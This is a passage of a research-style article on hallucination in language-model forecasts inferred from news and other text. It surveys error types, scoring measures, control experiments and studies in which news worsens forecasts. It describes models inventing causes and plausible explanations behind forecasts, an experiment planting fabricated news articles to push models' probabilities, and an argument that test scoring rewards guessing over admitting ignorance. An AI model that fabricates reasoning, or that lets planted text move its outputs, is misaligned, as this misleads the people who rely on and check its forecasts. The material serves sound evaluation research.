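# Hallucination in numerical forecasts that language models infer from text

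## What is a numerical forecast inferred from text, and what counts as a hallucination in one?

A numerical forecast inferred from text is a language model's estimate of a future number, based on text such as a news story, a hospital bulletin or a market commentary. The number may be a fuel price, next month's case count or the probability that a law will pass. Human forecasters do this by hand when, for example, an analyst runs a statistical model on past sales and then raises the December figure because she knows about a promotion. Language models can process text in bulk at low cost, but they make their own kinds of errors. They may name a cause that appears nowhere in the text, treat a rumour as a decision, or repeat a figure from their training data. People loosely call all of these errors hallucination. Developers try to reduce them with prompt rules, which are instructions in the model's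 input that limit what it may read, infer or output.

### The task

Ordinary time-series forecasting takes in past values and nothing else. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TiMi*, write the version with text as

$$\hat{x}_{L+1:L+S} = F_\theta(x_{1:L}, T)$$

where $x_{1:L}$ are the last $L$ observed values and $F_\theta$ is the forecasting system with its parameters $\theta$. $T$ is the exogenous text, meaning news, reports or notes from outside the number series that may bear on its future values. The output is the next $S$ values, and $S$ is the forecast horizon, for example the next 12 weeks.

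Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Key*, ask models for a full probability distribution over future values, given the history and the text. Their benchmark has 71 tasks in which the text is essential. In one, a series of cash withdrawals looks ordinary, but the text says that nobody will be able to reach the machine during a certain period. The right forecast for that period is zero, which a model could not infer from the past data alone. They include only "relevant" context, defined as text that does not make forecasts worse on average. That restriction is sensible for a reading test, but it excludes misleading or distracting text that does make forecasts worse, which a model may encounter when it reads unscreened news.

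The output can also be a single probability. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models questions from prediction markets, each with up to ten news snippets, and had them answer yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. Such a task may include no number series, in which case the model has to start from what it knows about how often such events happen.

### Three roles for the language model

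In the simplest arrangement, the language model produces the entire forecast. In Williams and colleagues' Direct Prompt method, the prompt contains the past values and the text, and the model writes a value for every future date. Repeating this 25 times gives a spread of forecasts.

Alternatively, the language model reads the text and passes a judgement to a numerical model. In *TiMi*, a language model with fixed weights processes the text, and a vector averaged from its internal representations steers which parts of a numerical network handle the series. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings and scores instead. A time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on many number series and forecasts new ones without reading text, proposes several continuations of the series. The language model ranks them by how well they fit the text and gives each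 completed path a score from 0 to 9. Every value in the final forecast comes from the numerical model. The language model can also mark the text as irrelevant to a given stretch, in which case the system picks among the candidates at random.

The remaining role is to adjust an existing forecast. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025) put a numerical model's forecast into the prompt and tell the language model to change only the parts the text bears on. They took the idea from human forecasters, who have long used judgement to correct statistical forecasts. In *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose whether to keep the existing forecast, revise it or reconstruct it. Reconstructing means discarding the old forecast's shape, so the model is again writing the forecast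 itself.

How much a misreading can distort the forecast depends on the language model's role. A model that writes the numbers can turn a misread headline into any value, whereas one that ranks candidates can at worst pick the most alarming curve that the numerical model generated. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, such a ranking system cannot forecast a shock outside the range of those curves, even when the text plainly describes one.

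### Five kinds of error

Fabrication is stating a fact, cause or figure that the supplied text does not contain. For example, a model might read a bulletin that reports a rise in clinic visits and explain its forecast by a vaccine shortage that the bulletin does not mention. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (2026) warns that models can invent causal mechanisms and produce unjustified narratives when they explain a series without suitable constraints.

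A model over-reads when it draws a stronger, longer-lasting or more specific implication from something in the text than the text supports. For example, Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model correctly answered no. After reading headlines that called such a rise "likely", it answered yes.

A model can also base its forecast on text about the wrong subject. Another question in the same study was about applications to an academic programme called MATS. The retrieved snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model forecast the trucking show's registration dates.

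Look-ahead bias is apparent accuracy on past dates that comes from the model having seen the outcome in training. A model can recall such an outcome without being given any text. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a model that received no earnings transcript or financial data, yet gave a probability of about 0.97 that Amazon's capital spending had risen in the third quarter of 2020. Spending did rise, from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets. This case illustrates the risk, but one case cannot establish whether the model remembered the outcome or made a good guess about a growing company.

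Malformed number sequences are errors in the output itself, visible without reading any explanation. Bi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *NSW-EPNews*, had models forecast the next day's 48 half-hourly electricity prices in New South Wales and checked the answers for four faults:

- the program cannot parse the answer as a list of numbers;
- more than ten values match prices from the history;
- at least twenty values sit at the same fixed distance from the previous day's prices;
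- any single value occurs more than five times.

These checks are crude. A flat line can be a reasonable forecast for a series that varies little, but it would fail the last check. Bi and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks do not cover deeper semantic or causal errors, so a well-formed sequence based on an invented power-station failure would pass.

### Measuring the error

Two measures serve for forecasts of values. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares:

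$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\hat{x}_t - x_t| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2$$

Lower is better for both MAE and MSE. MAE is in the units of the series. MSE squares the errors, so it is much more sensitive to a few large ones.

Suppose influenza has accounted for about 2.0% of clinic visits for some time, and a model must forecast the share for the next three weeks. Using the history alone, it forecasts 2.0% for each week. After reading one alarming report about a hospital ward filling up, it forecasts a steady climb instead.

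| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | | |
| Forecast from history only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| Forecast after the report | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.577 |

The history-only forecast misses by 0.1, 0 and 0.2, while the forecast made after the report misses by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0. The second forecast's MAE is seven times as large and its MSE about 35 times as large, with more than half of its squared error coming from the third week. The report did not mislead about direction, since the share did end slightly higher, and the worse forecast would have scored better on a test of direction alone. The model misjudged how much one ward could imply for a whole region, and for how long.

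For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (f_i - o_i)^2$$

Take the question of whether the influenza share will exceed 3.0% in the third week. It does not. A forecast of 0.05 scores 0.0025, and a forecast of 0.6 made after the same alarming report scores 0.36. The second forecast is worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which scores 0.25.

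### Why a wrong forecast need not be a hallucination

All three measures depend only on the number and the outcome, not on the reason behind the number. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation for language models in general. It defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treats factual correctness as a different matter. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Games where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the answer "Tokyo" is out of date but not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

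Bang and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the input, and extrinsic if the training data does not support it and the input can neither support nor refute it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intrinsic example in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, but a model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Over-reading is also intrinsic, because the forecast claims more than the input supports. The invented vaccine shortage is extrinsic if nothing in the training data supports it. Recall fits neither category, because the remembered figure is correct and matches the training data. It counts as an error in this field because the task was to infer the number from what a forecaster could have known on the date in question.

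A forecast can therefore be wrong even when the text was accurate and the model read it correctly, because something happened that nobody could foresee. The model may also understand the text but get the arithmetic wrong. Ashok and colleagues had models explain how a text should affect the forecast before giving any numbers. The models often explained the effect correctly but then gave forecasts that were not substantially better than those made without the text, a failure the researchers call the Execution Gap.

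The opposite case, an accurate forecast with an invented explanation, is harder to catch. Suppose the influenza model had correctly forecast 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2, but had explained the dip by a school closure that no report mentions. Its MAE and MSE would both be zero. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility by separately scoring a model's answer, the sources it cites and the chain of events it proposes. The sources and events are compared with a reconstruction made after the outcome was known. Models that could search dated news and had to draw up a causal graph chose the right answer 64.4% of the time, but their graphs recovered only 9.8% of the events ranked most important in hindsight. The matching is strict, requiring similar wording and a date within seven days, and a model can miss an important event without inventing one. Even so, many of the right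 answers could have had poor reasons behind them.

How often this kind of luck occurs probably depends on the task. On the *Context is Key* tasks, Ashok and colleagues found no case in which an incorrect explanation led to an improved forecast, meaning one with at least 50% less error in the part that the text concerned. A specific series of values is hard to guess by chance, whereas a coin flip answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

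### Three controls for testing whether a model reads

When accuracy cannot show that a model used the text properly, an experimenter can change the text and see whether the forecast changes. The simplest control is to run the same system on the numbers alone and compare the forecasts.

That comparison can mislead, as Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantics or Structure?*, an audit of three published systems that combine text with number series. In two of them, switching off the text branch raised the average MSE by 1.9% and 7.5%, but only because the switch also removed a column of numbers calculated from the series' own history. When they left the branch on and replaced the text, the average MSE never changed by more than 0.2%. They tried an empty string, the fixed phrase "Time series data point.", text from another date, text from an unrelated field, and even a sentence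 listing the true future values. The audited systems encode text with GPT-2 and BERT, two small, old language models, so the result does not carry over to a current model that reads a prompt.

The second control is therefore irrelevant text, which keeps fluent language in the input but removes its connection to the forecast. This control can also show that a model does use what the text says. *Fidel-TS* (2025), a benchmark that pairs number series with text, includes such a test of a model called FIATS. Using text from random other time steps clearly raised the model's MSE on every dataset, about as much as removing the text did.

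The third control, placebo text, is balanced or uninformative text that shows whether the mere presence of text moves the forecast. Unlike a story from an unrelated field, it can be on the same topic as the forecast. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured how far planted news articles could push a model's probabilities. Because any article on the subject might move them, they also gave each forecaster five balanced articles per question. The average probability of "yes" rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the forecaster, and they subtracted this from the effect of the planted articles. They also ran each forecaster twice on unchanged input, since language models sample their answers at random. For one forecaster, the two runs differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5 between runs.

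In the influenza example, a model that uses text correctly would forecast 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 with no text, and the same after an article about the trade balance. Its forecast should stay close to those values after a balanced article on influenza. If even the alarming report leaves the forecast unchanged, the model may not be using the text at all. If the balanced article consistently produces 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 across runs, the hospital ward in the alarming report has little to do with the rise.

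## How does reading the news turn a correct forecast into a wrong one?

In November 2025, Karkar and Chopra reported the simplest of these controls, a comparison with and without text. Four language models answered 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with it. The news lowered average accuracy only slightly, from about 64% to 62%, but it changed many individual answers in both directions. The models' written reasoning shows how some correct answers became wrong.

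### The experiment

Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, three websites where people bet on or predict future events. The questions came from January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. They removed little-traded, private and trivial questions, such as one about a daily coin flip, which left 392. They then drew 25 from each of six categories: politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics.

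The models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which could search the web. The prompt asked for reasons for "no" and for "yes", a first probability, a check for overconfidence, and a final answer with a confidence level. For the second run, Karkar and Chopra entered the text of each question into a search engine and added news snippets from the results to the prompt, using only snippets that predated the question.

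The researchers removed some search results that turned out to be later than that. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* treats such leaks as a main reason to distrust tests on past events. Any leak the researchers missed would usually make the news look more helpful than it was, so leaks are unlikely to explain the losses.

### Three examples

On 11 June 2025 the question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. The correct answer turned out to be no. Without news, the model did not know the current level of the index, so it considered several possibilities. It put the chance at about 10% if the index was at 5,800, 25–40% if it was just below 6,000, and 50–65% if it had already reached 6,000. It combined these into a forecast of 34% and answered no. With news snippets reporting that the index had just returned to 6,000, the model gave 54% and answered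 yes.

Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias, meaning that the model gives recent news too much weight against historical patterns. The model's written reasoning points to a narrower problem with the range it had already given for an index at 6,000. The new estimate lies inside that range, so the news mainly supplied a missing fact. The model considered it roughly as likely as not that the index would rise the required 0.8% or so in two trading days, but the chance is a little under 30% if daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. The model also counted strategists' higher year-end targets as support, although a December target implies almost nothing about the next two days.

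The second example, the question about tariffs on China, illustrates what they call rumour overweighting, in which a model treats speculation as settled. In their account, the model first answered no with 0.85 confidence, then switched to yes after reading headlines from late April and May. But in the full reasoning they print for this question, the model answers no both times, and its probability of a rise above 150% goes from 0.12 to 0.42. The printed question also dates from 11 April, so the search should have excluded those headlines. The account may describe a different run.

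The printed reasoning shows how far news can move an estimate, even when the answer doesn't change. Part of the shift was reasonable, because the snippets reported existing tariffs as high as 145%, information the model had lacked, and exceeding 150% from there takes a much smaller increase than it had first assumed. But even a small increase requires a decision, and the headlines indicated only that such a decision was possible.

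Karkar and Chopra call the MATS mix-up "definition drift" because the news changed how the model interpreted the question. Without news, the model gave a 58% chance, based on the academic programme usually opening applications around March, which led to the correct answer. With the snippets, its estimate fell to 35%, on the grounds that exhibitors register months before a trucking show held in late March. The model's reasoning included the point that "applications" was an odd word for a trade show and that the name might mean something else, but this raised its estimate by only five points. The error began with the search, which used only the question's wording and so returned news about the best-known MATS, the trucking show.

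### Accuracy by category

The totals in the table are more informative than three chosen examples, which cannot show how often news makes forecasts worse. A 54% forecast that turns out wrong is also not necessarily a bad forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each category, averaged over the four models. Each model answered 25 questions per category, so each percentage is also the number of correct answers out of 100.

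| Category | Without news | With news | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| All | 63.7% | 62.2% | −1.5 |

Correct answers fell from 382 to 373 out of 600, but far more than nine answers changed. Based on each model's net change in each category, at least 33 answers went from right to wrong and at least 24 from wrong to right. The true numbers are probably higher, because opposite changes within a model's 25 questions in a category cancel out.

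Some of these changes may be due to chance. Karkar and Chopra used a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, but they report no repeat runs to measure the remaining variation. One question changes a model's score in a category by four percentage points, so GPT-4.1's rise in Finance from 40% to 68% means seven more correct answers. Averages across the four models are steadier, but all four answered the same questions, so one misleading set of snippets could lead them all to answer wrongly.

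Karkar and Chopra attribute the losses in Entertainment and Technology to recency bias and to noise in the added text. Many financial questions depend on a current price, which a model does not have without news. The S&P 500 example suggests that this is why forecasts in Finance improved, even though the model got that question wrong.

The effect of news also differed between models. GPT-5, the newest of the four, gained five correct answers overall and did not do worse in any category. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost three, GPT-4.1 five and DeepSeek-R1 six. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that newer models handle news better, but they are a reason not to assume that today's much stronger models would lose accuracy in the same way.

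Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, which are probably miscalculated. In Geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 questions correctly but scored 0.40, far worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5. Suppose that a model answers yes only when it considers yes at least as likely as no. A correct answer then adds at most 0.25 to the sum of squared gaps, and a wrong one at most 1. The worst possible score with 22 correct answers is

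$$\frac{22 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1}{25} = 0.34$$

GPT-4.1's score with news, 0.46, also exceeds its ceiling, which is 0.43 for 19 correct answers.

The likely cause is how "no" answers are handled. A model that answers no with 0.9 confidence gives yes a probability of 0.1, so if no is correct, the answer should score 0.01. Entering the 0.9 as the probability of yes gives 0.81 instead. The printed records store the model's confidence in no for the S&P 500 question without news, but the probability of yes for the MATS question with news. Accuracy does not depend on these numbers, so it is the more reliable measure here.

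### Selecting the news first

Unselected news can also worsen forecasts of number series, as Wang, Feng and colleagues showed in *From News to Forecast* (2024). They trained Llama 2, an open language model, to continue series of numbers written as text, using prompts that also contained background facts such as dates, weather or economic figures. They compared prompts with no news, with all the news they had collected for the period and place, and with only the news that a second language model had selected. The table gives the MAE, with the change from the no-news condition in brackets.

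| Series | No news | Unfiltered news | Filtered news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 206.08 | 250.75 (+22%) | 180.96 (−12%) |
| Australian dollar exchange rate | 0.00544 | 0.00637 (+17%) | 0.00483 (−11%) |
| Californian road traffic | 0.0154 | 0.0189 (+23%) | 0.0143 (−7%) |
| Bitcoin price, in dollars | 2,760 | 2,880 (+4%) | 2,680 (−3%) |

Compared with no news, unfiltered news made all four forecasts worse and filtered news made them better. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfiltered news does harm because long inputs weaken the model and because irrelevant stories lead it to infer false causes. Their experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because it did not test equally long but plainly uninformative text.

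GPT-4 Turbo, the model that selects the news, first lists what could raise or lower the series over short and long periods. It then picks the stories that fit the list and writes a reason for each. Those reasons go into the forecasting model's prompt, so an invented reason can distort the forecast even when the story is true. In one published example, a headline in which Elon Musk praises Bitcoin is paired with a reason about price drops after negative statements by national banks, although the researchers may have mixed up two entries.

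Because the first list contains only general ideas about what moves a series, Wang and colleagues added an agent that reviews past errors. It works in a loop:

1. The forecasting model makes forecasts for past dates that the researchers held back from training.
2. The reviewing agent, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the errors, the selected stories and all the other stories available.
3. It names stories that the selection missed and suggests how they could have affected the outcome.
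4. From these suggestions it writes new selection rules, and the researchers select the news again and retrain the forecasting model.

For a forecast of the Australian dollar on 10 January 2021, for example, the agent cited a report from the day before about a lockdown in Brisbane and proposed rules about nervous investors and lower consumer spending.

The reviews did not help consistently. For Bitcoin, the first selection gave an MAE of 2,970, worse than using all the news, and the second lowered it to 2,680. For the exchange rate, the third selection raised the error to 0.00563, higher than with no news. The filtered results in the table come from the round with the lowest MSE for each series, which was the fourth for electricity, the third for traffic and the second for the other two. Picking the best round by its final score makes filtering look better than a forecaster could expect on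 new data. The forecast dates also fall within the period covered by GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so the agent may have been trained on text that revealed which events proved important.

The reviewing agent can also read too much into the news. Its instructions include a format for reporting a missed story but not for reporting that no story was missed. In one case the exchange-rate forecast had no error, yet the agent named Saudi Arabia's aim of net zero emissions by 2060 as a missed story. In another it proposed the 2019 launch of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign as an influence on currencies.

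### Later results

*From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reused Wang and colleagues' news and three of their number series, and added newly collected Bitcoin prices as a fourth. A fine-tuned language model given the news was less accurate than the best number-only model on every series. Its typical error on Bitcoin (the square root of the MSE) was 2,378, compared with 1,157 for a standard machine-learning method that used only past prices.

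How a system condensed the news also mattered. When a language model summarised the articles without guidance, the Bitcoin error rose to 2,008, from 1,108 without news. Traffic forecasts also got worse, but electricity and exchange-rate forecasts improved. Liu and colleagues' full system uses a trained model to judge how useful each article is and keeps more of the useful ones. It had the lowest error on all four series in their main comparison, but its lead on electricity is doubtful because they report its error as both 372 and 382, and the best number-only model had an error of 375.

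An example from Liu and colleagues shows how hard it is to learn from past errors which news matters. The task was to forecast the Australian dollar for the week from 31 May 2019, on a scale where the exchange rate was about 696. The error was 10.0 without news, 2.1 with a headline about a climate protest in Melbourne, and 10.2 with a headline about a Chinese threat to rare-earth supplies. Liu and colleagues treat the protest as a useful domestic signal, but it has no obvious bearing on a currency, and chance variation between two runs of the model seems at least as likely an explanation. A system that learns from whatever lowered past errors can learn false rules from such chance improvements.

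Other recent results favour news. In *DualCast* (2026), real news gave a lower percentage error than no news in eight of nine combinations of series and forecast horizon. Its effect on direction was less consistent, and for the Chinese share index HS300 it improved direction at only one horizon. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), giving the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash better descriptions of events lowered its error by 7.3% on Time-MMD, the benchmark on which Sridhar and colleagues found three older systems insensitive to their text. *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) finds that text helps in only some of 14 forecasting tasks. Gains were more likely when the text model was capable, the numerical model was relatively weak and the text added information that the past values lacked.

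For yes-or-no questions, the main contrary evidence comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater that compared ways of searching for news. Its forecaster had a Brier score of 0.123 without search. With three fixed queries and the weaker of two search services, the score was almost the same, 0.122. When the model could choose its own queries, follow up on what it found and use the better service, the score improved to 0.114. On questions from prediction markets alone, this kind of search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085.

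Karkar and Chopra used a single query with no follow-up, which is closer to the fixed search that barely helped. A model that could search again might have found the right MATS. Alur and colleagues also suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit from search because those studies gave the model the market's price, which already reflects much of the news. Leaks may have slightly inflated Alur and colleagues' own results, since they estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date.

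Giving a model more news does not make up for poor search. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports that adding all the earlier news to the latest item did not consistently improve small models' forecasts. Lu and Zhang found that average forecasts of "yes" rose with the number of retrieved articles.

Even when adding news improves a forecast, the content of the articles may contribute little to the improvement. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, Ning and Zhu (2026) forecast Australian electricity prices for the next 24 hours. Adding only two counts, the number of recent articles and the number of those that the language model failed to process, lowered the MAE by 3.0%. Also adding an encoding of what the model had extracted from the articles brought the reduction to 3.6%, but the difference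 between the two reductions was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, a method that used only past prices had an MAE 22% lower than that of their model without text.

Counting the extracted items by category made another version of their forecast much less accurate on 20 July 2026. The forecast drew on more articles that day than on any other day of the test, but prices stayed below 140 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour in every region. The version that used both article counts and categories missed by an average of 150 dollars, compared with 12.8 dollars for the version that used only article counts.

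The extracted content was also often unreliable. Ning and Zhu told the language model to use no outside knowledge, and a program checked that every quotation appeared in the source. A human review still found at least one unsupported element in the content extracted from 17 of 20 sampled articles. They did not estimate how much these errors affected the forecasts.

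## Why do language models treat weak or irrelevant text as strong evidence?

A model asked about an academic programme was given articles about a trucking show, and they lowered its estimate by 23 percentage points. Poor search explains why it received the articles but not why they changed its estimate. Three causes are plausible. The model may count any text on the topic as support for the event. Its training may have rewarded guessing over answering "I don't know". A figure that happens to appear in the text may also pull the estimate towards it. Forecasting experiments provide direct evidence on the first cause, but the evidence on the other two comes almost entirely from questions about known facts, so applying it to forecasts is an inference.

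### On-topic text as support

The most direct evidence comes from the runs in which Lu and Zhang planted no articles. They used 500 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and only 15% of the outcomes were "yes". They tested two open models that are small by current standards, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B. For each question, the system searched 17.4 million news articles, limited to those a web crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date. The model rated each retrieved article for relevance, condensed the highest-rated ones into bullet points and made five forecasts, and the system took the median.

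On the same 500 questions, Qwen's average forecast was 0.33 without news and 0.49 with it, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 0.15 to every question would have scored 0.127. The average forecast was also higher when the system retrieved three to five articles (0.46) than when it retrieved none (0.20). That comparison is weaker because it uses different questions, and more may be happening in subjects with several recent articles.

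The Brier score can be split to show where the damage came from:

$$\text{Brier} = (\bar{f} - \bar{o})^2 + \text{Var}(f_i - o_i)$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast and $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happened, in this case 0.15. The squared term is the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low overall, and the variance term covers all other error. The last two columns of the table show this formula's results for Lu and Zhang's averages.

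| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Due to the average being too high | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, news, "calibrated" version | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

With news, the models ranked the questions about as well as before but gave nearly all of them higher probabilities. About nine tenths of Qwen's loss came from the higher average probability, and for Hermes the other error fell slightly. The articles did contain some useful information. When one question resolved yes and another resolved no, Qwen gave the higher probability to the one that resolved yes 71% of the time without news and 72% with it.

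News coverage may encourage models to treat weak text as strong evidence, because it reports a proposed ban but not another week without one. Lu and Zhang's system may also have added to the problem. Its rating prompt covers how relevant an article is, but not how strongly it supports an answer. Its summary prompt requires specific details and rules out vague statements, so the summary could easily omit a hedge such as "according to one unnamed official". The forecasting prompt then requires at least three reasons for "yes" and three for "no", even if the articles offer none.

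Lu and Zhang's balanced placebo articles also raised the forecasts, and they worsened every forecaster's Brier score. But some of these articles contained evidence. One article, for a question about whether the digital currency issuer Tether would become insolvent in 2025, reported invented subpoenas from two regulators and a reserve shortfall of nearly a billion dollars. A careful reader who believed it would also have raised the probability of insolvency, so part of the rise may have been a reasonable response to the content.

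Fabricated articles that favoured one answer could push many forecasts across 0.5, and the publisher's name made almost no difference to their effect. The average shift was 0.215 with the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the most common outlets in the collection. Lu and Zhang conclude that the forecaster ignores where a report comes from. However, the publisher's name may have been lost when the model condensed the articles, since the summary prompt has no instruction to include it.

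The "calibrated" version in the table had a better Brier score, 0.184, but it differed from the ordinary version in both its prompt and its filter. The prompt told the model to rely on base rates and to be sceptical of speculative reports. The filter kept at most five articles, all rated at least 5 for relevance, while the ordinary version kept up to ten rated at least 4. The experiment cannot show which of these changes produced the gain. The prompt also stated that most questions of this kind resolve "no", which was true of the test questions. A model could lower all its forecasts because of that sentence without reading any article more carefully. Balanced articles moved this version the most, by 0.07, even though its prompt warned that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. This is probably because the added articles made up a larger share of the few it kept.

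Another change kept the prompt's wording but had the ordinary Qwen forecaster make a separate forecast from each article and one with no article, then took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, which suggests that several articles together push a forecast up more than one does, as if the model treated each as further evidence for "yes". The median still scored much worse than Qwen did without news (0.159), so even single articles probably pushed its forecasts too high.

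Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, varied the wording of invented company announcements while holding their facts constant, which Lu and Zhang did not do. Each announcement combined three factors that could be changed independently: whether the share price had recently risen or fallen, whether uninformative commentary sounded positive or negative, and whether earnings had beaten analysts' expectations. Six small models, with 0.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, then forecast whether the share price would rise or fall. In five of the six, changing the tone affected the forecast more than changing the earnings result did.

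Empty text may have outweighed evidence in some of the models because they did not understand the evidence. When Khaybullina checked whether they could interpret the numbers, accuracy ranged from 51%, about the same as a coin flip, to 96%. The effect of the earnings result also varied widely, from almost nothing to 87 percentage points. A model that cannot tell whether earnings beat expectations can base its forecast on little besides the recent price and the tone.

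Larger and newer models handle news better on average. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight recent models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them search for news. News improved the Brier score of all eight, from 0.209 to 0.173 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.247 to 0.233 for the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B. An archive of pages saved before the forecast date produced about four fifths of the gain, so leaks cannot explain most of it. Models that read more pages also tended to gain more, whereas Lu and Zhang's small models gave higher forecasts the more articles they had.

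Still, the newer models made some of the same mistakes. Averaged over the eight models, news changed forecasts on 41 questions from worse than a constant 0.5 to better, but changed forecasts on 11 from better to worse. In the research records that Wang, Wang and Deng examined, several models gave more weight to a launch window relayed on social media than to a newer official statement. They infer that the models give more weight to a report's specificity than to its source and date. In another case, a model applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin because it matched the evidence to the question by topic rather than by the exact event. These are selected cases, so they show that current models still make such errors, but not how often.

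This study also did not measure whether the newer models lean towards "yes", but a stock market result suggests that some kind of lean persists. According to *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), models that could look up prices and news predicted gains in 69–76% of tasks, although only 51% of the returns were positive. The news may not be the cause, since the models may have learned in training that shares usually rise. Their predicted returns were typically 14–44% as large as the actual ones, so they did not exaggerate the size of the moves. Such small predictions are reasonable because returns are so hard to predict.

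### The incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of training and testing models makes them less likely to respond that a text contains nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that imitates its training text faithfully must make errors on such facts, even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

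Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, but developers want high scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with invented content.

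Suppose a bulletin reports that a hospital ward is filling up, and a test question asks how long the rise will last. There are four possible ranges, and the bulletin contains no clue. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so it earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is the better strategy however little the model knows. Kalai and colleagues propose to change this by subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence level given in the instructions. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score becomes

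$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for answering. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty of 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of 1, it should stay silent about the hospital ward, and with a penalty of 9 it should answer only when it is almost certain.

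The mathematics is sound, but it shows only what a model trained for high test scores would learn. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained with credit for abstaining to one trained without it. They do reprint earlier OpenAI results for GPT-4 that fit their account. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the model gave to its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

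Forecasting itself need not reward guessing. If a model believes that an event has a 15% chance and says 0.15, its expected Brier score is 0.1275. If it says 0.6 instead, the expected score is

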